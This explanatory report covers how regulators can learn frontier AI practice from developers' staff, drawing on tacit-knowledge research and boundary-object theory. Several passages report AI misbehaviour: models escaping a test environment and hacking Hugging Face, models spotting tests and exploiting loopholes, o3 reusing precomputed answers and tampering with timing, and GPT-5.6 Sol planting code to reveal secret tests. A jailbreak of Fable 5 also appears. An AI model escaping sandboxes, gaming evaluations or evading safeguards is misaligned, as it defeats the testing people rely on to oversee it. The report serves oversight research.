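# How regulators learn current frontier AI practice from developers' staff

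## Who needs to know what about frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems that companies build on them. A general-purpose model can do many jobs, such as writing text, producing computer code and analysing images, whereas older AI programs each did only one. A few companies, the developers, train these models, and their staff hold most of the detailed knowledge of how the models are made, how well they work and where they fail. Governments want that knowledge because they have begun to test the models, write rules for them and, in the European Union, enforce those rules. Officials can read what developers publish, demand documents, run their own tests, talk to engineers or hire them. In some older industries, they also place inspectors inside firms.

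### From training run to product

Work on a frontier model begins with pre-training. Engineers assemble a very large body of text, code and images and feed it to a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. The training procedure adjusts those numbers until the network predicts the data well, which can take thousands of specialised chips months. In post-training, staff then refine the model with examples, ratings and practice tasks so that it answers questions, uses software tools and refuses some requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from over 100 experts, finds that gains in ability increasingly come from this later stage, including from letting a model use more computing power on each answer. This makes oversight harder, because a government can see that someone has built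 a large data centre but cannot see a new post-training method from outside the company.

Before release, staff run tests on the model called evaluations. To test whether it could help with cyberattacks, for example, someone has to choose the tasks, decide which tools and how many attempts the model gets, and settle what score would be alarming. A low score may mean that the model lacks the skill, or that the testers wrote poor instructions or gave up too early. A person who has run such tests is much more likely to be able to tell which than a person who only reads the score. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the test, so testers could miss a dangerous ability before release.

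Someone then decides whether to deploy the model. According to the same report, several companies released models with additional safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies had to judge how much doubt to tolerate and how much a safeguard reduces it. Outsiders saw only the decision and whatever reasons the companies published.

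*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines models that developers use inside their own organisations, for instance to write code or speed up research. Staff often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request and may let them change experimental code or start new training runs. These internal systems don't generate the signals that a public product does without anyone having to ask, such as user complaints, press coverage and outside research. Kwon and Casper describe a circle in which "oversight requires information that only oversight could compel". They conclude that regulators cannot reliably establish on their own which internal systems exist, what those systems can do or how the company uses them.

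Developers also lack some of the information that governments lack. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems gain abilities quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. When a developer's own tests are inconclusive, its engineers can usefully explain why to an official, but they cannot supply the missing result. Developers do make some information public, and in 2025 twelve companies published or updated documents describing how they plan to manage risks as their models improve. But most such risk management remains voluntary, so companies choose much of what outsiders learn.

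### The public bodies and their powers

In this report, an oversight body is any government body whose job includes understanding frontier AI, whether or not it has legal powers. A regulator is an oversight body that can impose binding requirements on developers. Of the three oversight bodies discussed most often in connection with frontier AI, only the European one is a regulator.

The UK's AI Security Institute is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It says it has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in funding per financial year, and AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported in October 2026 that the government would invest a further £120 million. The institute tests leading models before their release and says its collaborations with companies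 bring "privileged access to their development approaches". It has no statutory power to require the testing or the access, so both depend on developers' agreement.

President Biden's administration created the American counterpart in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. The Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and in 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its 2025 task list, reproduced in MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand*, is based on voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. In July 2026, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* credited the centre with some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, but pointed out that nobody in the federal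 government or at the companies has a legal duty to listen to it. The centre has also stopped publishing its assessments.

Its budget is small by any estimate. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, from November 2026, gives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British figure. Transformer estimates about $15 million for 2026 by adding half of a two-year loan, and says the UK institute has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. Both funding ratios imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million; they differ because only Transformer counts the loan.

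The European Commission's AI Office is the only regulator of the three. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against companies that provide general-purpose models. The European Commission, in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, says the office can request information, request access to a model in order to evaluate it, require measures against a risk, restrict or recall a model, and fine its provider up to 3% of global annual turnover. The office sent its first formal requests for information before the end of that month. Yet the Commission also says that its "first tool of choice" remains the technical compliance dialogue, a conversation with a provider's staff about how the company assesses and reduces risks.

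The number of staff available to exercise those powers depends on who is counted. According to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, told the European Parliament that the office employs more than 140 staff. She said over 40 of them work in its AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds. Much of the rest of the office does other work, such as promoting European AI. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports 71 people in the two units that deal with compliance and with the risks of the most advanced models, and about 40 further posts during 2027. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose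 models by 2030.

These figures show that legal power and technical staff are concentrated in different institutions. The AI Office has considerable power to compel developers, but fewer technical staff than the British institute to decide what to ask for and read the responses. The British institute has no such power. The American centre is closest to most of the leading developers and has the least money.

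Private evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research are not part of any government, although they do similar work to the public institutes and news reports sometimes confuse the two. METR measures how long and difficult a task an AI agent (a model that carries out many steps without supervision) can complete, and Apollo Research tests models for deceptive behaviour. They work under arrangements with developers, and AP notes that the largest companies can limit outside evaluators' access and dispense with their evaluations. Their findings may inform officials, but the evaluators do not have to answer officials' questions, and a company that gives them access does not thereby give the government access.

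### Facts, understanding and warning

An episode from July 2026 helps show what an oversight body may be missing. OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a secure test environment, used a previously unknown flaw in another firm's software to reach the internet, and hacked into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) called it the first documented case of its kind. Within days, Anthropic, another developer, said that its own models had hacked into three organisations during testing (AP, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, 2026).

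An official reading this news would first want facts about particular models: which versions were involved, what access they had, what is in the logs, and who at the company knew about it and when. These questions have definite answers that someone at the company can write down and a regulator can demand.

A complete set of answers could still leave the official at a loss, because understanding them requires knowing how the work is done. The official would need to know, for example, what engineers ordinarily mean when they call a test environment secure, why they would let a model under test come anywhere near the internet, and which line in a log would make an experienced tester stop the run. Officials need enough working knowledge of current practice to ask the right question, judge the answer and notice what is missing. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies agent evaluations,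 gave AP an example. Earlier methods for testing an agent that books flights checked only whether the final booking was correct, so they could pass an agent that had made a huge mistake on the way. An official who knows this will ask for the record of every step instead of accepting the pass mark.

Officials also need warning of what developers' staff expect in the coming months, before there is an incident to investigate or a product to assess. The UK institute's original mission, according to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, was to "minimise surprise" from rapid and unexpected advances. European law partly meets this need by requiring providers to notify the Commission once they know that they are developing one of the most advanced models. Officials learn from this notification that a model is coming, but rather less about what it will be able to do. Developers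 also announce ambitions. Kwon and Casper quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on his goal of a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. His research staff will know whether the work is on schedule well before anyone in government does.

In practice, one of these needs can be met without the other. An academic may understand evaluations very well but have no facts about an unreleased model, and a regulator may hold a thousand pages about a model without recognising which one matters. The needs also depend on each other, and understanding is the more important. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that a formal European request has to identify the information it seeks. Officials can therefore demand only what they already know exists or have reason to suspect. Kwon and Casper find the same difficulty in a bill before the US Congress.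 The bill would let regulators request code, data and the trained model, but they would first have to know which company to investigate, and they would have no reason to start if a system were used only internally.

### How quickly the knowledge dates

An oversight body that learnt all of this today would have to learn it again fairly soon. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. An official who still used the older figure would have underestimated the length of these tasks by a factor of about three, and the newer figure is now somewhat dated too.

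The second figure comes from the AI Security Institute, which compared the hacking abilities of closed and open-weight models. Closed models stay on the developer's computers, while anyone can download open-weight ones. In 2026 the institute found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. A developer can add safeguards to a closed model or withdraw it, but nobody can recall an open model that people have already downloaded. For hacking, then, the lag is roughly the time officials have between learning what a closed model can do and anyone being able to download a model that can do the same. If the lag holds, models that led the field when the AI Office's powers began in August 2026 will have open equals in hacking between December 2026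 and March 2027, when the office may still be filling the posts it expects for 2027.

Different kinds of knowledge about frontier AI go out of date at different rates. Facts about a model lose much of their value when its successor arrives. Facts about internal systems may lose value even faster because, as Kwon and Casper point out, staff can keep modifying those systems without any release to mark the change. An understanding of how testers work probably lasts longer, but it also goes out of date. Someone who learnt to read evaluations before models began to recognise when they were being tested would now trust some results too much. Advance warning is useful for the shortest time because it only helps before the event.

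The pace of change affects the choice of channel. A written disclosure is information that a developer sends or publishes in documents. It gives officials a stable record that they can check, compare and use as evidence, but it includes only what its writers knew and thought worth including when they finished it. Direct contact, a live exchange with a developer's technical staff, lets an official follow up a vague answer or ask what has changed since last month. It also takes more of everyone's time and leaves less of a record for others to check. Which of an oversight body's three needs, for facts, understanding and warning, can written disclosure meet, and which require direct contact?

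## Knowledge that practitioners have not written down

How regulators can learn from a developer's staff depends partly on whether the staff could write down what they know. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use in their work but have not written down, or cannot write down fully. The idea comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist turned philosopher, who observed that we can know more than we can tell. For example, most people who can ride a bicycle could not explain how they keep it upright.

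The sociologist Harry Collins has studied how scientists learn from one another for some five decades. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, he separates three kinds of knowledge that Polanyi's term "tacit knowledge" had covered. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe if someone made the effort. It stays unwritten because a group keeps it secret, or because the person who has it doesn't realise what the other person needs to hear. Somatic tacit knowledge is what bodies can do, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group, and people acquire it by taking part in the group's life, as they do with a native language.

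People can write down relational knowledge, though usually only a bit at a time. Collins thinks that people can in principle put somatic knowledge into words too, because science can work out how a body balances, but a learner who read the result would still have to practise. He sees no foreseeable way to write down collective knowledge. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, he gives the example of a master baker. Machines can do much of the baker's work, but they cannot judge how far a finished loaf may fall short and still be acceptable. *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge* (2013) disputes the collective category, arguing that the evidence for it shows only that people influence one another, not that a group knows something. On either view, a newcomer has to spend time among practitioners.

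Collins points out that all three kinds of knowledge feel the same to someone who lacks them, and that they mostly occur together. An official who cannot follow an engineer's explanation will therefore find it hard to tell whether the engineer is holding something back, has forgotten to mention it or cannot put it into words.

### Copying a laser, a measurement and a bomb

In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at much higher pressure than earlier ones. It was small and fairly cheap, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. For *The TEA Set* (1974), Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and interviewed their staff and then staff at the five North American laboratories from which the technique had come.

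Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even when these included unpublished papers and internal reports, though several had tried. Staff from the laboratories that succeeded had visited a working laser, telephoned the people who ran it or taken part in a staff exchange. Of the twelve transfers of knowledge that Collins mapped, four involved someone moving for longer than a visit. Two people told him of failed attempts to learn from a person who had all the details but had never built a laser.

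Some of the difficulty was ordinary secrecy. Scientists in laboratories that competed for grants answered a visitor's questions but volunteered nothing, so a visitor who didn't know what to ask learned little. One scientist told Collins that he had "always told the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". People admitted to this tactic only when Collins pressed them with detailed technical questions.

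But often the experts did not know what mattered either. One source laboratory gave out equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very precise. A British laboratory found the electrodes impossible to machine. Another filed them roughly by hand, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge* includes a simpler example. A circuit diagram shows the lead to a capacitor but not how short it has to be.

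Collins conceded that he had chosen a case that suited his argument, since the field was new and much of the skill was in visible objects. His later study of sapphire is more useful in one respect, because it follows a single team from failure to success. A crystal's quality factor, or Q, measures how slowly its vibrations die away. Physicists wanted a material with a very high Q for the mirrors of gravitational-wave detectors. For about 20 years, a group at Moscow State University had reported Q values for sapphire of up to 400 million. Until the summer of 1999, nobody outside Moscow had measured more than about 50 million, and some Western scientists doubted the Russian figures.

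*Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) describes how a Glasgow University team spent a week in Moscow in 1998, after which a Russian physicist, called Chekhov in the paper, spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q reading. Chekhov left a Russian crystal behind, and the Glasgow team tried twenty ways of suspending it over three weeks without getting above about 20 million. They passed 100 million after another week of work with Chekhov in June 1999.

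The Glasgow team had learned several small things from watching Chekhov. He hung the crystal on a much shorter thread than they did, and used fine Chinese silk that he greased with lard or by running it behind his ear. He also saved hours by making his trial runs in a poorer vacuum and keeping the best vacuum for the final measurement. The Moscow group had published the advice about grease in a book that recommends pork fat, but the exact amount can't be put into words. The Glasgow team's leader said that they mostly learned patience. Before, if several runs in a morning gave the same value, they would have been tempted to accept it as the Q of the crystal. Chekhov would keep changing tiny details for days before he believed the value.

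The visits also led the Glasgow team to trust the Russian results. They were convinced after only a few days in Moscow, before anyone had shown them a high reading, and they stayed convinced when Chekhov told them that the crystal he had left was not as good as he had said. They turned out to be right, and their trust kept them working. But that trust was based on the care and skill they had seen, which is a concern for oversight, because an official who spends a week with capable engineers may become just as convinced of a claim that is wrong.

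MacKenzie and Spinardi argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) that if everyone stopped designing nuclear weapons for long enough, later generations would have to partly reinvent them, because some of the knowledge exists only in people. The version of the study in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* draws on interviews with nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. The designers had the world's fastest computers and programs of up to a million lines, but they said they still relied on judgement to decide which parts of a program's output to trust. A new designer needed about five years to become useful. One designer tried to put all the knowledge into a classified textbook but gave up because it was "too dynamic".

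A second line of evidence came from the history of the atomic bomb. The first plans for the Los Alamos laboratory, where the United States built the first one, provided for fewer than fifty people, but the technical staff grew to around 3,000. Soviet physicists then received a detailed description of the bomb from a spy and set out to copy it. They took about four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to invent it.

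The nuclear evidence is weaker than the laser evidence, for reasons that Mackenzie and Spinardi partly acknowledge in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* The Soviet Union had to build a plutonium industry in a country devastated by war, which would have taken years however much its scientists knew. Mackenzie and Spinardi also accept that people willing to take short cuts might build a crude device reasonably quickly. And some of the designers who stressed the importance of their own judgement were arguing against a ban on nuclear tests, which gave them an interest in stressing it. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes an American experiment that suggests unwritten knowledge matters less. The Livermore laboratory asked three young physicists with no weapons experience to produce a credible bomb design from unclassified sources, and they succeeded. But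 they did not have to build the bomb, and most of the difficulty at Los Alamos and in the Soviet Union was in turning a sound idea into a working device.

### Is it only a matter of cost?

*The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness* (2000), by the economists Robin Cowan, Paul David and Dominique Foray, disputes this way of thinking. In their view, most of what people call tacit is knowledge that nobody has yet found worth writing down. Writing takes experts' time, and it is worthwhile when many people will use the result for a long time. Some groups also work from written rules that nobody consults any more because members learned them long ago. An outsider who sees no document in use may wrongly conclude that none could exist.

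Some of Collins's own evidence supports them. By the time he published the laser study, a journal article had provided scale drawings, instructions for making a special tool and the manufacturers' part numbers. In the sapphire paper, Collins proposes an easy way to write more down. He suggests that experimenters report how difficult a result was by stating how many months the first success took, how many set-ups they tried and how many runs a new sample usually needs. With that information, the Glasgow team would have known to be patient without anyone having to travel.

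The weapons laboratories provide another test of the economists' view, because their incentives changed. The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992, so designers could no longer settle disagreements with a test. Gusterson (2005), an anthropologist who studied the designers, found that they then recorded their knowledge more carefully, as the economists would predict. Better records did not remove the uncertainty, however. He also describes design teams who worried that an ageing weapon might fail because someone had replaced one glue with another.

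The economists' argument is weakest for knowledge that the expert has not noticed. The laboratory that gave out the electrode equations would gladly have added that a banister rail was good enough, if anyone there had known. More money for writing would have produced a longer set of equations without that fact. The detailed journal article had a similar limit. An American laboratory that wanted to follow it first telephoned the authors to ask whether the tolerances were really correct, and after the call decided to make the electrodes from a different material.

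So the economists are probably right about most unwritten knowledge, but they are likely to be wrong about more of it in a new field, where experts are still finding out which details matter. Their argument also implies that if frontier AI methods change every few months, staff have little reason to write them down, because few people will read a document before it goes out of date.

An official should still be slow to accept that some knowledge cannot be written down. *At the margins of tacit knowledge* (Lynch, 2013) shows that the distinction between tacit and explicit knowledge has been used to gain advantage in labour disputes and to defend professions' autonomy. People who say their work depends on judgement no outsider can examine may be right, but the claim also protects them from examination. A reasonable test is to have them try to write down what they know and see what a competent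 reader can do with the result.

### Fluency without practice

Building a laser takes hands-on training, but officials can understand a developer's work without spending years there, because they don't have to train models. They need to ask sensible questions of people who do, and judge the answers. Collins and his colleague Robert Evans call this ability interactional expertise, meaning fluency in a specialist field's language and judgements, gained by talking with its practitioners rather than by doing the work. CoLab's *Interactional Expertise* defines it as speaking a discipline's language without being able to practise the discipline independently.

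Interactional expertise differs from having read about a subject. The British laboratories had read articles about the TEA laser but could not tell from them which statements to take seriously. Someone with interactional expertise could say that the precision in the published equations looked excessive and would know whom to ask, but still could not build the laser. Collins and Evans call the ability to do the work itself "contributory expertise". According to *Experiments with interactional expertise*, peer reviewers, members of review committees and specialist journalists depend on the interactional kind, since they regularly judge work they could not have done.

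Collins tested the idea with an imitation game, adapted from Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass as a person. An expert puts questions to a real practitioner and to someone who only talks like one, and judges try to tell from the answers which is which. Collins had by then spent more than 30 years among physicists who study gravitational waves. One of these physicists wrote seven technical questions, which Collins and another physicist in the field answered. Nine other gravitational-wave physicists then read the disguised answers. *Faking it for physicists* (2006) reports that seven could not tell which set was the physicist's and two chose Collins's.

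Colour-blind people are a less unusual case. They cannot see colours as others do, but they have spent their lives among people who talk about them. In Scientific American's *Scientists Know Better Than You*, Collins recalls that questioners with normal colour vision could not distinguish them from people who saw colours normally. *Experiments with interactional expertise* reports that people with little exposure to a group's talk did not pass in the same way. The colour-blind people therefore seem to have passed because of their exposure to talk about colour, rather than a general talent for sounding convincing.

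One can still object that Collins had only learnt to sound right, and seven written questions about a subject with a settled vocabulary don't rule this out. Fluent people often pass for people who understand, and an official could pick up the vocabulary of AI testing in a few weeks and do harm by using it without understanding it. Collins replies that bluffing would not have been enough, because Physics World's *Spot the physicist* and his own accounts treat the test as one of fluency under questioning by an expert, who can ask things that no textbook answers.

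A later, larger test strengthens the reply. A physicist at Cardiff set eight questions, and the organisers compared Collins with gravitational-wave physicists, physicists from other fields and other sociologists. Collins reports that his marks compared well with the specialists' and were markedly better than the other two groups'. He also marked the answers, and his marking was closer to the specialists' than the other groups' marking was. The marking is more informative than the answers, because someone who has only memorised the right phrases will struggle to grade a stranger's explanation.

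However, the same person, the theory's own author, performed best in both games, and he has been cautious about what his result shows. Rodrigo Ribeiro and Francisco Lima have argued that he underrates practice. Collins and Evans (2016), in *A thousand words is worth a picture*, reject the criticism, but they have no large body of tests to cite on people who had to make real decisions using what they had learnt from talk.

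The main practical difficulty for officials is time. Collins took decades, and nobody has established how many conversations an official would need in order to judge an answer about a frontier model. A fluent official would also be a poor teacher of the work itself, like the failed go-betweens in the laser study. A government that wants its own staff to run evaluations needs some who have run them before.

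### What is unwritten in frontier AI

Collins's studies did not cover AI developers, so applying them to frontier AI is an inference, and they fit only in part. AI staff do little with their hands, so somatic knowledge hardly matters. They can also send a colleague the exact code for a test, whereas Chekhov could not send Glasgow the exact amount of grease. A larger share of AI work should therefore be easy to transfer. The knowledge that is hard to transfer is mostly about deciding what to try and what to believe.

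**Drawing out a model's full ability** is the closest parallel to the sapphire measurement. A tester gives the model a task, reads what it did, and may notice that it gave up because it misunderstood a tool. The tester then rewrites the instructions, adds a better tool or allows more attempts, runs the test again, and has to decide when to stop. In Moscow and Glasgow, nearly every mistake made the crystal look worse than it was, much as poor instructions can lower a model's score. A team that accepts the same low score after three tries may be underestimating the model, as the Glasgow team underestimated the crystal before they met Chekhov.

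The developer will normally keep secret the scores of an unreleased model and some of the tools its staff use. Staff often don't write down how many set-ups they tried, how many hours they spent or which changes raised the score, but these are easy to record and are almost exactly what Collins wanted physicists to report. The sense that a model can do more than it has shown is hard to write down, because it comes from having watched many models fail in many ways.

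**Reading a training anomaly** takes similar judgement, with more money at stake. *PaLM* (Chowdhery, Narang, Devlin and colleagues, 2022) gives an unusually frank account of how Google trained one of its large language models. Engineers watch the loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts its data and should fall during training. In the largest PaLM run, the loss spiked about 20 times. Each time, the team went back to a copy of the model saved about 100 steps before the spike and skipped a few hundred batches of data, and the spike did not return. They suspected bad data, but the same batches caused no spike when fed to a different saved copy, so they had a remedy without a full explanation.

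That remedy can be explained in a paragraph, so it was never really tacit knowledge. It was unwritten until the team published it, and a company that regards its training methods as a commercial advantage would now probably keep it secret. It is harder to write down how to judge whether an odd curve will correct itself, or whether to halt a run that occupies thousands of chips. An official reading the log afterwards would see that the team restarted the run, but might not know whether this was routine or alarming.

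**Judging when a result is an artefact**, meaning a product of the test rather than the model's ability, is where AI differs most from sapphire. A falsely high Q was hard to get, but a model can easily get a falsely high score by having seen the answers in training or by exploiting a loophole. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how OpenAI's o3, when asked to write a fast program, found and returned the correct answer that the scoring software had already computed, and also interfered with the timing.

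Once testers know a trick, they can add it to a checklist, and METR's account has made this one public. They would find it much harder to write down when a score looks too good and the record of the run needs checking, because the next trick will be different. Some of this knowledge may also be collective, since testers have to agree on where a clever shortcut ends and cheating begins, and they seem to settle this case by case.

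If staff are keeping something secret, an official needs the developer's consent or a legal power to get it, and more conversation will not help much. If they simply haven't written it down, an official who knows enough to ask a precise question will often get it. If they find it hard to put into writing, the official will learn more by going through one evaluation with the person who ran it, from the first failed attempt to the final score, and asking at each step why they did not stop there.

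## Translating between engineers and officials

An official who has learned from an engineer how an evaluation went usually has to explain it to someone else, such as a lawyer, a minister or a minister's adviser. Even an accurate explanation can mislead, because engineers leave out conditions that their colleagues take for granted, such as how hard the testers tried and what results are normal. People in other professions don't know those conditions and tend to fill the gap with assumptions from their own work.

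Engineers use "jailbreak" for any method of getting a model past its safeguards, and they expect almost every model to have some. Officials who hear that someone has jailbroken a model are more likely to think that its safeguards have failed. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon got past the safeguards of Fable 5, a model that Anthropic had just released, and used it to find software flaws and write code that exploits them. The US government restricted the model within days. According to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*, Anthropic replied that most of its models could have done the same. Two people could therefore agree that there was a jailbreak but disagree about whether it mattered. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* reports that government and industry had no shared view of when a jailbreak is severe enough to warrant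 alarm.

### How professions cooperate without agreeing

In *Image and Logic* (1997), the historian of science Peter Galison argued that physicists could work closely with people from other fields without sharing a theory or even a purpose. He called the setting a trading zone, after anthropological studies of peoples who develop a simplified language, or pidgin, to trade goods while disagreeing about what the goods mean. One of his main cases is the laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology where physicists and engineers developed radar during the Second World War. The physicist Julian Schwinger learned to present his calculations about electromagnetic fields as simple circuits of the kind radio engineers already used, so the engineers could use his results without following the theory.

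A boundary object is a document, number or category that two professions use but understand differently. The term comes from *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (Star and Griesemer, 1989), a study of a zoology museum in Berkeley between 1907 and 1939. The museum depended on its director, a wealthy patron, university administrators, and amateur collectors and trappers. *Boundary Objects*, a university guide to the idea, describes these groups as having different concerns. The director wanted evidence about how species adapt to their surroundings, while a trapper might mainly want to be paid. A dead animal labelled with where and when it was caught suited both.

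Susan Leigh Star later complained, in *Ceci n'est pas un objet-frontière !* (2010), that most people who borrowed the term "boundary object" had kept only the idea that one object can mean different things. In her account, the object also has to fit the groups' work, and people go back and forth between a loose common version and more exact versions of their own. A number that all the groups quote but can't use in their work would not qualify.

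Paul Carlile, who studies organisations, was more interested in how much effort it takes to share knowledge. *Transferring, Translating, and Transforming* (2004) describes the early design of a vehicle, in which the groups responsible for styling, the engine, climate control and safety shared an engineering tool. People who already use words in the same way can transfer knowledge by sending it. If they use the same words differently, they have to translate it by working out what each side means. If the knowledge threatens someone's interests, they have to transform it by negotiating and changing what they had planned or believed. For example, a larger engine may need a higher bonnet, which the stylists will not welcome however well the engineers explain it.

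A trading zone is therefore a setting for continuing contact, and a boundary object is something that people use there. Carlile's steps describe how hard the exchange will be. A developer can transfer a model's version number to a regulator by email. Explaining what the model's test score means takes translation. If the score implies that a minister should drop a restriction she has just announced, even a perfect explanation may not be enough.

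### One test and three results

In June 2026 METR (2026), the private evaluator, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's new flagship model, and tried to estimate its time horizon. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that a model completes half the time. METR's test has about 230 tasks, which are mostly software and research work and take a person from one second to more than 20 hours. METR records how often the model succeeds and fits a curve to the results:

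P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b log t))

Here t is the time a person needs, and METR chooses a and b to fit the results. The time horizon is the value of t at which the probability is one half. The formula can give a time horizon far longer than any task in the test.

Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one case its intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed a task's secret tests, and in another it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

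| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all (attempts discarded) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | none given |

An official who saw only the 11-hour estimate for Sol would probably be reassured. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours, so Sol would look like the weaker model. But the confidence interval for Sol includes 16 hours. Also, when METR counts a cheating attempt as a failure, it learns that the model did not complete the task honestly, but not whether it could have.

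The 270-hour estimate would have the opposite effect. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* converts it into nearly seven weeks of full-time work, and an official might conclude that companies could soon hand whole research projects to the model. The estimate gives the model credit for answers it got by cheating. It is also far outside the range of the test. None of the tasks takes more than 30 hours, according to METR's March 2026 analysis of its own method, and The Decoder counts only five that take 16 hours or more.

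METR got the 71-hour estimate by discarding the cheating attempts, which left it with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The upper end of the confidence interval is 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. The estimate may still be the most tempting of the three because it looks like a sensible compromise.

METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. Based on the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI had shared, it judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models. That judgement would have been more useful to officials than any of the three estimates, and officials had a decision to make. On the day METR published its results, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) announced that the model would initially go only to a small group of partners, at the US government's request.

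A short conversation with METR's staff could have prevented each of these errors, if the official had asked questions like these:

- **Whose hours are these?** They are hours of a skilled person's work. One of the measure's main authors, in a METR post from January 2026, warns that people mistake them for the time a model can work independently.
- **How did you score the cheating, and what would you get if you scored it differently?** This would have turned any one of the estimates into all three.
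- **How many of your tasks are as long as the answer you got?** For both 71 and 270 hours, there are none.
- **What kinds of work does the result apply to?** It applies mostly to software and research. The January post says that time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model has to use a computer by looking at the screen.
- **What do you believe about this model, and why?** The official would then hear METR's actual judgement, and that it depends partly on scores from the company that made the model.
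- **Could OpenAI have stopped you from telling me this?** METR says that OpenAI had a legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information. It also says that it changed no conclusions after OpenAI's review, but that the public should not rely on its evaluation as formal oversight.

METR's full post answers most of these questions, but people usually repeat the number without the post. METR's chart of time horizons is not enough by itself to support several conclusions that people draw from it. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) describes optimists who use the chart to claim that human-level AI is close, worriers who use it as evidence of coming catastrophe, and chief executives who have changed their strategy because of it.

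METR's staff are also not the best people to ask about some weaknesses in their own measure. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that METR relied on a very small, biased sample of its peers to find out how long the tasks take people. The January post concedes part of this, since most of the longer tasks have only estimated times rather than times measured with a person. An official with enough interactional expertise to ask about scoring should take the same questions to a critic.

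### Two thresholds

Lawyers need categories that determine who has a duty, and some of these depend on technical numbers. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model is among the most capable, and so poses "systemic risk", once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs. A common rule of thumb estimates this number as six times the number of adjustable values in the model times the number of tokens, or word fragments, in its training data. A model with 100 billion adjustable values and 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 9 × 10^24 operations, which is just under the threshold, and another 2 × 10^24 in post-training would put it over.

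To an engineer, the total compute used to train a model is a rough sign of what the model can do, and it becomes a worse sign as methods improve. She would expect little difference between a model just below the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations and one just above it. For a lawyer, the difference is large, because the provider of the second model has to notify the European Commission and take on extra duties. But the lawyer treats the threshold as a presumption, not as the point where danger begins. The provider can try to persuade the Commission that its model is an exception, and the Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold.

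The threshold works quite well as a boundary object in Star's full sense, because each profession has an exact use for it. Engineers can estimate the total before they start training, and lawyers can use it to determine who has to notify. It causes trouble when one profession forgets how the other understands it. An official may assume that a model below the threshold is harmless, even though a model can also gain ability by using more computing power on each answer, which the total leaves out. An engineer may count only the main training run, because colleagues use "training compute" to mean that, even though the legal threshold applies to the cumulative total.

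A developer's capability threshold describes what a model would have to be able to do before the company took stronger precautions. METR, for example, judged that Sol did not reach the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's document on managing severe risks. In the 2025 version, one sign of this level is that a model lets OpenAI make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustain that pace for several months.

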